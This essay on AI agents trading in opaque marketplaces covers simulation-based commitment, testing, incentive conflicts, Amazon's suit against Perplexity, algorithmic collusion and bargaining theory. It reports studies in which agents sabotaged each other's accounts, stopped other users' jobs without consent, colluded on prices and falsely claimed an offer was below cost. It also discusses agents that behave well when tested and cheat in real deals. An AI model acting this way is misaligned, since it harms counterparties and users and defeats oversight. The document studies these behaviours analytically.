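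Firms in a marketplace almost never have the full configuration of each other's agents, even when they rent the same model. If the supplier handed over its model's weights, the buyer could run them but would learn little by reading them. Lin and colleagues describe such weights as incomprehensible to other agents, which is why they had their agents write code instead. To run the agent properly, the buyer would also need the systems it relies on. If the copy checks how many tents are in the supplier's warehouse, the buyer must have access to the real stock database or invent an answer, and an invented answer may change what the copy does next.

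Even with a complete copy, the buyer needs proof that the supplier will use the same agent in the deal. Tennenholtz's model assumes this, because a shared computer runs the programs the players submit. In a marketplace, each firm runs its own agent, so a supplier could show the buyer an honest agent and deploy one that cheats. The buyer's ε program would run the honest copy and cooperate every time, and the supplier would get 5. Attestation, which is signed evidence of the software that ran on a machine, could partly solve this problem. The marketplace operator could also run both agents, but it could then see both firms' limits, and some operators are also traders.

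Repeatable behaviour is a problem for agents based on language models. The ε program tolerates an opponent that acts at random, but only if the opponent is as likely to cheat in a copy as in the deal. This condition can fail by accident. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in how a prompt is worded, so a copy that receives slightly different messages may act differently. A supplier can also make the condition fail deliberately. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that a simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation, but a commercial agent might find out from a payment that never clears or a delivery address that doesn't exist. An agent that is honest in every simulation and cheats in every real deal defeats the ε program completely.

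The computation that simulation requires is a smaller obstacle when only two firms are involved. With ε = 0.3, the programs need 3.3 calls on average and still deter cheating. Each call may involve a whole negotiation between language models, though, and with ε = 0.1, about 4% of chains exceed 30 calls. With three or more firms, the number of simulations can grow rapidly because each program has to run all the others. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the tenth layer alone would contain about 350 simulations, and the process might never end. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they all stop at a matching depth. A marketplace operator could supply such a sequence.

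Even if firms could meet all these conditions, most would refuse to let a counterparty run their agents. In the example order, the supplier's lowest price is 70 and the buyer's highest is 100. With a copy of the supplier's agent, the buyer could make it a final offer of 85, see whether it accepts, and keep halving the range until it finds the supplier's limit after about five runs. The buyer could then offer 71 in the real negotiation and keep 29 of the 30 in gains from trade. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld similarly says that financial traders don't reveal how their software works because one trader's gain is usually another's loss.

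*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the ε program to players with private information, so that each program can reveal different information depending on the other program. This still requires programs that can run each other, so the other obstacles remain.

The supplier's reluctance mainly concerns price. It has much less reason to hide whether it will ship what it promised, because a buyer that is sure of honest delivery will pay more. The two firms could therefore keep their negotiating agents private and put the exchange into a short program that both can read. Cooper and colleagues suggest smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that neither party can change alone, as one use of the theory. Such a program can hold the buyer's payment and release it when the carrier records a delivery. It meets most of the premises because it is short, open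 and predictable, but it cannot check that the tents in the box are the ones the buyer ordered.

### Testing without the real counterparty

A firm that cannot run a copy of the other side's agent can still test its own agent before deploying it, but the result of a deal depends on both agents. A buyer's agent may be safe with one supplier's agent and lose money with another, and neither firm has both agents. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach, and they list evaluating several agents together among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

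Access to every agent would help, but the number of pairs to test grows quickly. A marketplace with 50 buyers' agents and 50 suppliers' agents has 2,500 pairs. Whenever one firm changes its agent's prompt or model, the test results for 50 of those pairs go out of date. If each firm makes one change a month, keeping the results current would require 5,000 new pair tests every month.

Firms therefore test against invented counterparties, usually other language-model agents instructed to act as suppliers or customers. These tests help find obvious faults, such as an agent that reveals its limit when asked. They predict how well an agent will do in the market much less reliably, because the results depend on the firm's guess about which counterparties the agent will meet there.

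Suppose a buyer orders goods worth 100 at a price of 80 and must choose between two agents to handle the purchase. The trusting agent pays on delivery. It gains 20 if the supplier is honest and loses 40 if the supplier ships a substitute worth only 40. The careful agent spends 5 to inspect the goods before paying, so it gains 15 from an honest supplier and loses 5 when it rejects a dishonest supplier's goods. The better choice depends on what share of suppliers cheat.

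| Share of suppliers that cheat | Trusting agent's average gain | Careful agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the firm's guess) | 17 | 14 |
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% (the real market) | 5 | 10 |

If the firm fills its test with 5% cheats, the trusting agent does better than the careful one, but in a real market with 25% cheats it earns half as much. Even ten thousand simulated deals would not reveal the mistake, because they would only make the estimate for a market with 5% cheats more precise.

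Invented counterparties also tend to resemble the people and models that created them. This was a risk in the MACH Alliance's tent purchase, where one working group wrote every agent. If a firm uses the same model on both sides of a test, the simulated supplier may never try a trick that the buyer's agent would fall for.

Real counterparties adapt, too. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, a language model judging the programs classed only 9.9% of the agents' responses after the first stage as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Suppliers that notice a weakness in a buyer's agent would probably adjust to it similarly, so a fixed set of simulated suppliers becomes less realistic once the agent is in use. A firm can prepare for this by having a language model search for ways to beat its agent and improve on each attempt, much as Lin and colleagues' method does. This can uncover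 serious weaknesses, but it can't show how many real suppliers will exploit them.

A supplier might also let buyers test its real agent through a trial connection without showing them its prompt or weights. Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that limits what such a trial can achieve. If each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other player observes, the stable outcomes are the same as if the programs were completely hidden. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A buyer that tests the supplier's agent with 200 practice orders sees only how it handles those 200, so the supplier can make the agent behave perfectly on practice orders and cheat on real ones, as long as it can tell them apart. Joint tests required by a marketplace operator would have the same weakness.

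According to Duclaux and colleagues, tests can deter cheating only if an agent cannot distinguish them from real dealings. A buyer can meet this condition by placing small, genuine orders under its ordinary account, paying for them and inspecting everything that arrives. The supplier's agent then cannot know which orders the buyer will inspect. This works for order sizes the buyer can afford to test. If it never places a $50,000 order as a test, the supplier can safely assume that any order that size is real.

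## How competition sets agents' interests against each other

A buyer has to disguise its test orders because a supplier can profit from cheating. The buyer's and supplier's incentives diverge even if both agents work exactly as their firms intend.

### Divergent incentives without misalignment

AI researchers call an agent misaligned if it pursues something other than what the people it works for want. An agent that follows its supplier's instruction to ship the cheapest substitute buyers will accept is therefore aligned, even though the buyer is worse off. If a supplier's agent instead gives 20% off to anyone who flatters it, the agent is misaligned, but buyers benefit. Research that makes agents more faithful to the people they work for would stop the discounts, but it would also make agents better at passing off substitutes.

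A developer can train its model to refuse some instructions, such as an order to lie to a customer, which gives buyers some protection from suppliers that use the model. However, a buyer usually cannot check which model a supplier's agent runs on, and an agent can drive a very hard bargain without lying.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which instructions alone set agents against each other. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to the same server software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs. In 120 trials per model, most trials with the older Sonnet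 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement, while 98% of trials with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

A truce between agents can still leave some of their principals worse off. In several of the Mythos 5 trials, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and the losing agents then gave up what their users had asked for. Firms in a marketplace rarely have as much access to each other's systems as these agents had, so the sabotage is weak evidence about trade. The contest is more relevant, because a buyer's agent could agree to a procedure that sounds fair but favours the supplier.

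### Four conflicts in one marketplace

Firms and users in a marketplace can have divergent incentives in at least four ways.

| Who is in conflict | What they compete for | What the losing side can see |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | The price | The price, but not the other side's limit |
| Rival sellers | The order | That it lost the order |
| User and the supplier of the user's agent | Commissions and control over what the user buys | Only the offers the agent shows |
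| Outside agents and the marketplace operator | Access to customers and their attention | The traffic, but not always that it comes from an agent |

Buyers and sellers may pay for better agents to get a better price. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, ask whether this will start an arms race that favours whoever has more computing power, data and skill. Suppose the buyer and the supplier in the example order would settle on 85, which gives each of them 15. Either can pay 4 for a better agent that moves the price by 8 in its favour, unless the other firm also upgrades. A firm that upgrades alone gets 15 + 8 − 4 = 19 and leaves the other with 7. If both upgrade, the price stays at 85 and each keeps 11. Each firm does better by upgrading whatever the other does, so both upgrade, and their combined gain falls from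 30 to 22.

The conflict between rival sellers usually benefits buyers. Suppose an order is worth 100 to the buyer, and one supplier can fill it at a cost of 70 and its rival at a cost of 74. The rival drops out once the price falls below 74, so the buyer pays about 74 and keeps about 26 of the 30 in gains from trade.

The company that supplies a user's agent may also profit at the user's expense. Stocker and Lehr call parties that secretly influence an agent "shadow principals", and their examples include model providers and advertisers. If a product costs 80 in one shop and 85 in another, and the more expensive shop pays the agent's supplier a commission of 5, the supplier gains 5 when the agent recommends that shop. The user pays 5 more, probably without learning of the cheaper offer. A uniform fee of 3% of the price also creates a conflict, because the supplier earns 2.55 from the sale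 at 85 but 2.40 from the one at 80. Meta's planned fee on sales made through Muse could create either incentive, depending on how Meta sets it. Stocker and Lehr point out that users cannot counter influence they don't detect, and that an agent earns trust by serving its user well, which makes it dangerous if it stops doing so.

Marketplace operators may lose money when agents do the shopping. Many platforms earn money from advertisements that people see while they browse, and an agent that goes straight to the product makes those advertisements less valuable. Amazon has sued over this kind of conflict.

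### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, dates the companies' public dispute to November 2025. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts.

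On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the federal law against hacking. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to navigate. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the person using it accesses Amazon's site. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's statement that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

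Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The appeals court had decided only whether to keep the injunction, so the lawsuit returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed.

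Amazon also began blocking Meta's agent Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had accepted. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, while Meta says Muse cannot see them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised pages it builds for shoppers. If Muse identified itself and handled passwords safely, that would resolve Amazon's security objections, but the companies would still disagree about who decides what shoppers see.

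The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not protect Muse as well as it protects the Assistant. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer, but Muse uses its own browser on a virtual machine in the cloud, so a court could decide that Meta, rather than the shopper, is accessing Amazon's site. Either way, a marketplace operator can still set terms of use and try to enforce them as a contract.

### Choosing an agent before the negotiation

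Each firm decides how its agent will behave before the agent meets any counterparties. Suppose a firm can deploy either a fair-dealing agent, which describes goods accurately and keeps to agreed terms, or an exploitative one, which misstates quality, invents deadlines or disputes invoices whenever this is profitable. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. Two fair agents get 3 each, and two exploitative agents get 1 each. When an exploitative agent meets a fair one, the exploitative agent gets 5 and the fair one gets 0.

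Here, however, the firm makes one choice for all of its agent's deals. It may not know who the counterparties will be, so it has to consider the whole market. Let *x* be the share of counterparties that deploy fair agents:

- A fair agent earns 3 from fair counterparties and 0 from the rest, so its average is 3*x*.
- An exploitative agent earns 5 from fair counterparties and 1 from the rest, so its average is 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*.

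The exploitative agent's advantage is therefore 1 + *x*, so every firm does better using that agent, whatever the firm expects of the market. The advantage reaches its maximum of 2 when all counterparties are honest.

This result depends on opacity. Suppose fair agents recognise an exploitative one with probability *d* before they commit to anything, never mistake a fair agent for an exploitative one, and treat any exploitative agent they recognise as badly as it would treat them. Against such counterparties, an exploitative agent earns 5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d*. This is less than the 3 a fair agent earns if *d* is above one half, so firms would then do better with fair agents. The firms could also hand the choice to a mediator they both trust.

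Shahidi and colleagues similarly argue that adopting agents can be rational for each consumer and firm but still lead to a poor result for the market. They expect this particularly where agents affect third parties, follow their principals' wishes imperfectly or have information that others lack.

### How profitable agents spread

Exploitative agents can spread even if no firm works through this reasoning, because firms copy whatever earns more. In a standard model of this process, each type's market share grows or shrinks each round according to how its earnings compare with the average. If fair agents start with 90% of the market and agents meet at random, the payoffs above give the following results.

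| Round | Share of fair agents | Fair agent's earnings | Exploitative agent's earnings | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

In every round, a firm with a fair agent can earn more by switching to an exploitative one. But by round 8, exploitative agents earn less than half of what fair agents earned at the start. A firm that compares itself only with its current rivals will not notice this decline, because exploitation still looks like the better strategy.

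A firm can also select an exploitative agent without meaning to. Suppose a retailer tests 20 versions of its agent's instructions and keeps the most profitable one. If that version makes the agent understate how many items are left in stock, the retailer has chosen a dishonest agent, perhaps without reading the conversations. A vendor that supplies agents to many retailers could pass the same instructions to all of them in a single update.

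The model leaves out forces that slow this process in real markets. Firms don't know exactly what their rivals earn, customers choose whether to come back, and courts punish some forms of cheating. Agents may also stop meeting at random if fair firms learn to find each other.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Conflict between principals can reduce what a group achieves even when nobody deploys an exploitative agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. It tests five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each scenario per arrangement. The scenarios cover four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding code before a release, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups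 sharing a food order or a booking.

In three of the settings, Paliskara and colleagues measured how close each arrangement came to the best possible result for the whole group. The table gives averages for two Anthropic models. In the teams it covers, agents could message each other.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
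| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

For the food orders and bookings, the measure was whether the group respected one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator respected the request about twice as often as the teams.

Some agents harmed other users directly. In the computing setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a manager judging only by total value would have favoured the models that interfered. In the shared orders, between 65% and 77% of team runs included at least one edit that went against the user's request.

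Many of the failures, however, came from poor coordination. As teams in the computing setting grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the shared orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but had it in view only about half to two-thirds of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 agents respected the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. In the clinic, better instructions to every agent raised the Opus 5 team's result from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's 84%.

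The experiment shows that separate principals can get poor results even when a good compromise exists and nobody has told their agents to exploit each other. It doesn't show how rival firms' agents would behave. The users' requests conflicted only mildly, and the researchers scored the group's result, whereas a supplier cares about its own share. Many of the successful remedies also relied on someone who could instruct every agent or appoint a leader. A buyer and a supplier have no such authority over each other, and neither wants to tell a shared coordinator its limit. Even if a coordinator knew both limits in the example order, 70 and 100, it could establish only that the firms should trade. It would still have to choose a price, and a higher price helps the supplier at the buyer's expense.

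### When rival sellers' interests coincide

Buyers depend on rival sellers to undercut each other, but sellers as a group earn more if none of them does. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. It is hard to deal with because each seller's agent may be doing what its firm asked, and a buyer who sees several similar prices cannot easily tell whether the sellers are competing. Courts usually look for evidence of an agreement before they punish price fixing, and in these cases there may be no agreement.

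If the order now comes up every week, the two suppliers from the earlier example, which have a cost of 70 and both quote 95, each earn an average of 12.5 a week. A supplier that quotes 94 instead earns 24 that week, a gain of 11.5. If its rival then starts a price war in which both quote 71, each earns an average of 0.5 a week. That is 12 less than before, so one week of the war wipes out the gain from undercutting. With eight suppliers, the gain is about 20.9 and each week of the war costs only 3, so the war has to last seven weeks to wipe it out. Collusion is therefore easier with few sellers. It is also easier if software watches rivals' prices, because an agent that matches a price cut within minutes leaves almost nothing to gain from making one.

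Some of the best evidence from a real market comes from Germany's petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues could not observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in stations' pricing (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024). Stations with local competitors earned higher margins after adopting the software, while stations without competitors did not. Where only two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, by 28% in an early version of the study. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests that the software gradually learned not to undercut competitors.

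In laboratory experiments published in 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found that simple learning programs, which could not communicate, learned to charge high prices and to punish a rival that cut its prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated the exercise with GPT-4, a language model now long out of date, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions strongly affected how high the prices went. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war, although nobody had told them to collude.

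In 2025 researchers from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported similar behaviour in simulated financial markets. As Fortune describes their working paper, AI trading agents left to themselves fixed prices and made a collective profit.

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 used newer models and found that collusion could begin almost at once. Three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, set prices for goods that cost each of them 10. When they had a private channel, one agent told the others in the first round that a price war would destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. Competing sellers with the same costs would also end up with the same price,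 though it would be close to 10, so identical prices alone don't prove collusion.

All of these sellers were Claude models with identical costs, which made collusion easier. Anthropic found that copies of one model often make the same choices without coordinating. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this similarity hurt the agents, because they all defected at the same moment and reduced their own scores. Anthropic expects agents in real markets to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different developers' models. But if rival sellers rent the same model, a buyer that asks all of them for a quote may get much less competition than it expects.

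### When losing customers deters a bad agent

Competition may also punish bad agents. A supplier that cheats its customers can lose them, and a company whose shopping agent steers users towards expensive shops can lose those users to a better agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for agents that are faithful as well as capable, and for reliable information about how they perform.

Theory supports part of this argument. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models AI providers whose interests differ from their users'. If the providers' interests relate to the users' in certain ways, competition guarantees each user a result at least as good as a perfectly aligned provider could give using only the information all the providers share. In one version of the model, however, each provider commits to a single policy that everyone can observe. Firms in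 an opaque marketplace cannot observe each other's policies, so customers must judge an agent by its results.

The threat of losing customers keeps a supplier honest only if they notice cheating often enough and would bring enough future business. Suppose a supplier earns 3 from each honest order and 5 if it cheats, so cheating once gains it 2. The customer notices with probability *p* and, if it does, withdraws *n* future orders, so the supplier loses 3*np* on average. Honesty pays if *p* is greater than 2/(3*n*). If the customer would place ten more orders, a 7% chance of noticing is enough, but if it would place only one more, the chance must be above two-thirds. A customer that will never return cannot deter the supplier this way unless it warns others.

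A slightly worse price is much harder for a customer to detect than a delivery of 80 tents when 100 were ordered. Suppose prices for comparable goods vary with a standard deviation of 10, and a user's agent pays 2 too much on average. Over 100 purchases, the standard error of the average is 10/√100 = 1, so the overpayment is twice the standard error, large enough to distinguish from chance. A purchasing department that places 100 orders a week could find the problem in a week if it recorded the normal price of everything it bought. A consumer whose agent makes two purchases a month would need more than four years, and the agent would have changed many times by then. In Project Deal, Anthropic's experimental market for real goods, people whose agents got them worse deals did not notice.

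Customers also need a better alternative. If every seller quotes 95, a buyer may suspect that the price is too high and still have to pay it. Buyers face the same problem if all the available shopping agents take commissions from shops.

Even attentive customers who can switch freely punish only the agents that serve them badly. A user who compares two shopping agents will tend to keep the one that gets lower prices, and may not know or care that it does so by inventing rival offers. Competition therefore rewards companies whose agents deceive shops, unless shops can recognise such agents and refuse to deal with them.

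## Bargaining when neither side knows the other's limits

Two firms that would both deliver what they promised can still fail to agree on a price. In the example order, the buyer would pay up to 100 and the supplier would accept 70 or more, but neither knows the other's limit. The buyer's agent offers less than 100 because the supplier might take less, and the supplier's agent asks for more than 70 because the buyer might pay more. If the buyer stops at 80 and the supplier stops at 90, they make no deal and lose the 30 in gains from trade.

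This failure requires both opacity and divergent incentives. If one company owned both firms, it wouldn't care how they divided the 30, so each agent could state its true limit and they would trade whenever the value exceeded the cost. If the firms' interests conflicted but each could see the other's limit, neither would mistake a possible deal for an impossible one.

### What two rational firms lose

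In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how two rational firms would bargain in this position. In their model, the buyer submits a sealed bid and the supplier a sealed asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two. Otherwise, they don't trade and can't try again.

In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the supplier's cost *c* each lie between 0 and 1, and every number in that range is equally likely. Each firm knows its own number and the range, but not the other's number. A slightly higher bid would win the buyer a few extra deals, but it would also raise the price of every deal the buyer would have made anyway. Any buyer with a chance of trading therefore does best to bid less than *v*. For the same reason, the supplier asks for more than *c*. The following pair of rules is an equilibrium,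 because neither firm can do better by changing its rule while the other keeps to its own:

- The buyer bids (2/3)*v* + 1/12.
- The supplier asks for (2/3)*c* + 1/4.

Under these rules, the bid reaches the asking price only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, so the firms miss every deal worth less than that. The gap *g* = *v* − *c* has probability density 1 − *g* for gaps between 0 and 1, so the firms' expected gains are the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) over the gaps at which they trade.

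| | Trading whenever it is profitable | Trading under the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for a deal | *v* is greater than *c* | *v* is at least *c* + 1/4 |
| Chance of a deal | 1/2 | 9/32 |
| Expected gains | 1/6 | 9/64 |

The firms realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. They miss about 44% of the profitable deals, but those are the least valuable ones.

The less the two sides know about each other's limits, the more they lose. In the example order, the buyer's limit is 100 and the supplier's is 70. If each firm knows only that the other's limit is between 0 and 200, the same rules, scaled up to that range, give a bid of about 83 and an asking price of about 97, so the order falls through. If they know that both limits are between 50 and 150, the buyer bids about 92, the supplier asks for about 88, and they trade at 90. Public price lists or records of past deals can therefore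 save some trades without revealing either firm's limit.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A marketplace operator might hope to design a better procedure than sealed bids. In the same year, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can solve the problem completely. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- One buyer and one seller negotiate over one indivisible item, and each cares only about its own expected profit.
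- Each knows its own value or cost but not the other's. The two numbers are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
- The ranges overlap, so a trade would be profitable in some cases and not in others.
- Either side can refuse to take part.
- No outsider puts money in.

Under these assumptions, no procedure leads self-interested firms to trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost. The theorem covers sealed bids, alternating offers, mediators and conversations of any length. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that in the standard example, no procedure can achieve expected gains above 9/64, about 84% of what the firms would gain if they made every worthwhile trade. Rational firms in that position cannot exceed this limit by using more intelligent agents.

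It is difficult to get both firms to report their limits truthfully. Suppose the operator asks each firm for its limit and arranges a trade whenever the buyer's number is higher. To remove any reason to lie, it charges the buyer the supplier's reported cost, 70, and pays the supplier the buyer's reported value, 100. A firm's own report then affects whether the deal happens but not the price that firm pays or receives, so it does best by telling the truth. But the operator collects 70 and pays out 100, and somebody has to provide the missing 30. An entry fee would not work, because a buyer with a low value expects to gain little and would stay away. In the standard example, any procedure that completes every profitable trade needs an average subsidy at least as large as the average gains from trade.

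The theorem does not apply to many real deals because they do not meet its assumptions. If both firms know that the buyer's value is at least 90 and the supplier's cost at most 80, they can fix a price of 85 in advance and always trade. Competition also helps, since a supplier that asks for far more than its cost may lose the order to a rival. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) follows trading rules from trading floors to markets of AI agents and concludes: "Impossibility results persist; only their cost moves." Agents make haggling faster and cheaper, so firms may attempt deals that were once too small to negotiate, but they still have the same reason to misstate their limits.

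### Why talking does not solve the problem

Language-model agents can tell each other their limits, but such statements are cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them and the listener cannot check them. A buyer whose limit is 100 and a buyer whose limit is 80 would both like the supplier to believe that they can't go above 75. If saying so lowered the price, both would say it, and the supplier would learn nothing from it. The theorem holds however much the two sides talk, so talking cannot help rational firms do better than its upper bound.

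*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation that failed after a false claim about cost. The seller, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4. The buyer, running on GPT-5.1, valued the good at 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost and asked for 34, although it had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would earn it a profit of 2.6. The buyer then estimated, in its own private reasoning, that the seller's cost was somewhat above 25. It offered 26 and said it could do no better, which was almost true. The seller rejected the offer, which would have earned it a profit of 3.6, and there was no deal.

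The conversation shows why it is hard to communicate honestly when haggling, because a real final offer looks the same as a bluff. As Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge, one conversation doesn't prove that the false claim changed the buyer's behaviour or that the model meant to deceive.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry more information the closer the speaker's interests are to the listener's. If a buyer needs its tents by Friday and the supplier has them in stock, the buyer has good reason to be honest about the deadline but no similar reason to reveal the most it would pay.

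### Showing agents each other's limits

The theorem applies only if the limits are hidden, so full disclosure looks like the natural remedy. Erdogan and colleagues tested it on ten models from four developers: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5; Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash; and xAI's Grok 4.3 and 4.7. In the main experiments, separate copies of one model played all the roles, each with instructions to maximise its own gain. The researchers supplied true information themselves, so no agent had to rely on its counterparty's claims.

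The agents negotiated in three settings. In the resource trade, two agents swapped units of two goods. Each agent held plenty of the good the other preferred, and they could exchange up to eight messages. In the bargaining setting, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price for one item, with a limit of two, four or six messages. A profitable price existed in every case. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. As in Chatterjee and Samuelson's model, a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least the asking price.

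Each setting had three levels of information.

| Setting | Least | Coarse adds | Full adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource trade | The agent's own values, and what each side holds | Which good the other agent prefers | The other agent's exact values |
| Bargaining | The agent's own value or cost, and the range of possible values | Whether a profitable price exists | The other agent's exact value or cost |
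| Auction | The agent's own value or cost | The order of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost | Everyone's exact values and costs |

Moving from coarse to full information helped some models and hurt others. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of the maximum possible gains that the agents realised.

| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
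| Resource trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full disclosure lowered auction gains for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents' prices still ranked buyers and sellers well enough that the resulting pairs could have realised over 99% of the possible gains. Trades failed because bids were too low and asking prices too high. With full information, sellers on every model set asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values.

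In the example order, a supplier that knows the buyer's limit is 100 may ask for 95, while a buyer that knows the supplier's limit is 70 may bid 75. Both know that a deal is possible, but they fail to reach one because each insists on most of the 30 between their limits. A supplier that didn't know the buyer's limit might have asked for less, for fear of losing the sale.

Hidden and disclosed limits therefore put different deals at risk. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's model, firms that hide their limits miss deals with small gains. In the auctions, full disclosure was most harmful where even the last profitable pair had a lot to gain, reducing the number of trades for nine AI models. Where the last pair had little to gain, disclosure increased the number of trades for several models, including GPT-6 Sol.

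These results also held when agents faced different models rather than copies of themselves. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four models from different developers, full disclosure lowered auction gains for all six combinations, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In bargaining, it improved results for every combination when the possible gains were small, but worsened them for the three combinations that included GPT-5.1 when the possible gains were large.

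### Finding value and capturing it

An agent can use information about its counterparty to find a better deal for both, or to capture a larger share for its own principal. The resource trade illustrates the difference. In an example using values from the experiment, agent A has three units of good X and one of good Y, and agent B has one of X and three of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55, while B values each unit of X at 95 and each unit of Y at 5.

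| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, it can see that an even swap should suit them both. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain from giving up three units for one, and can demand that exchange instead. This raises A's gain by 90 and lowers B's by 190.

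Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while lowering both the other agent's gain and the total. In markets where agent B had the greater opportunity for extraction, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total and A's fell by 22.5%.

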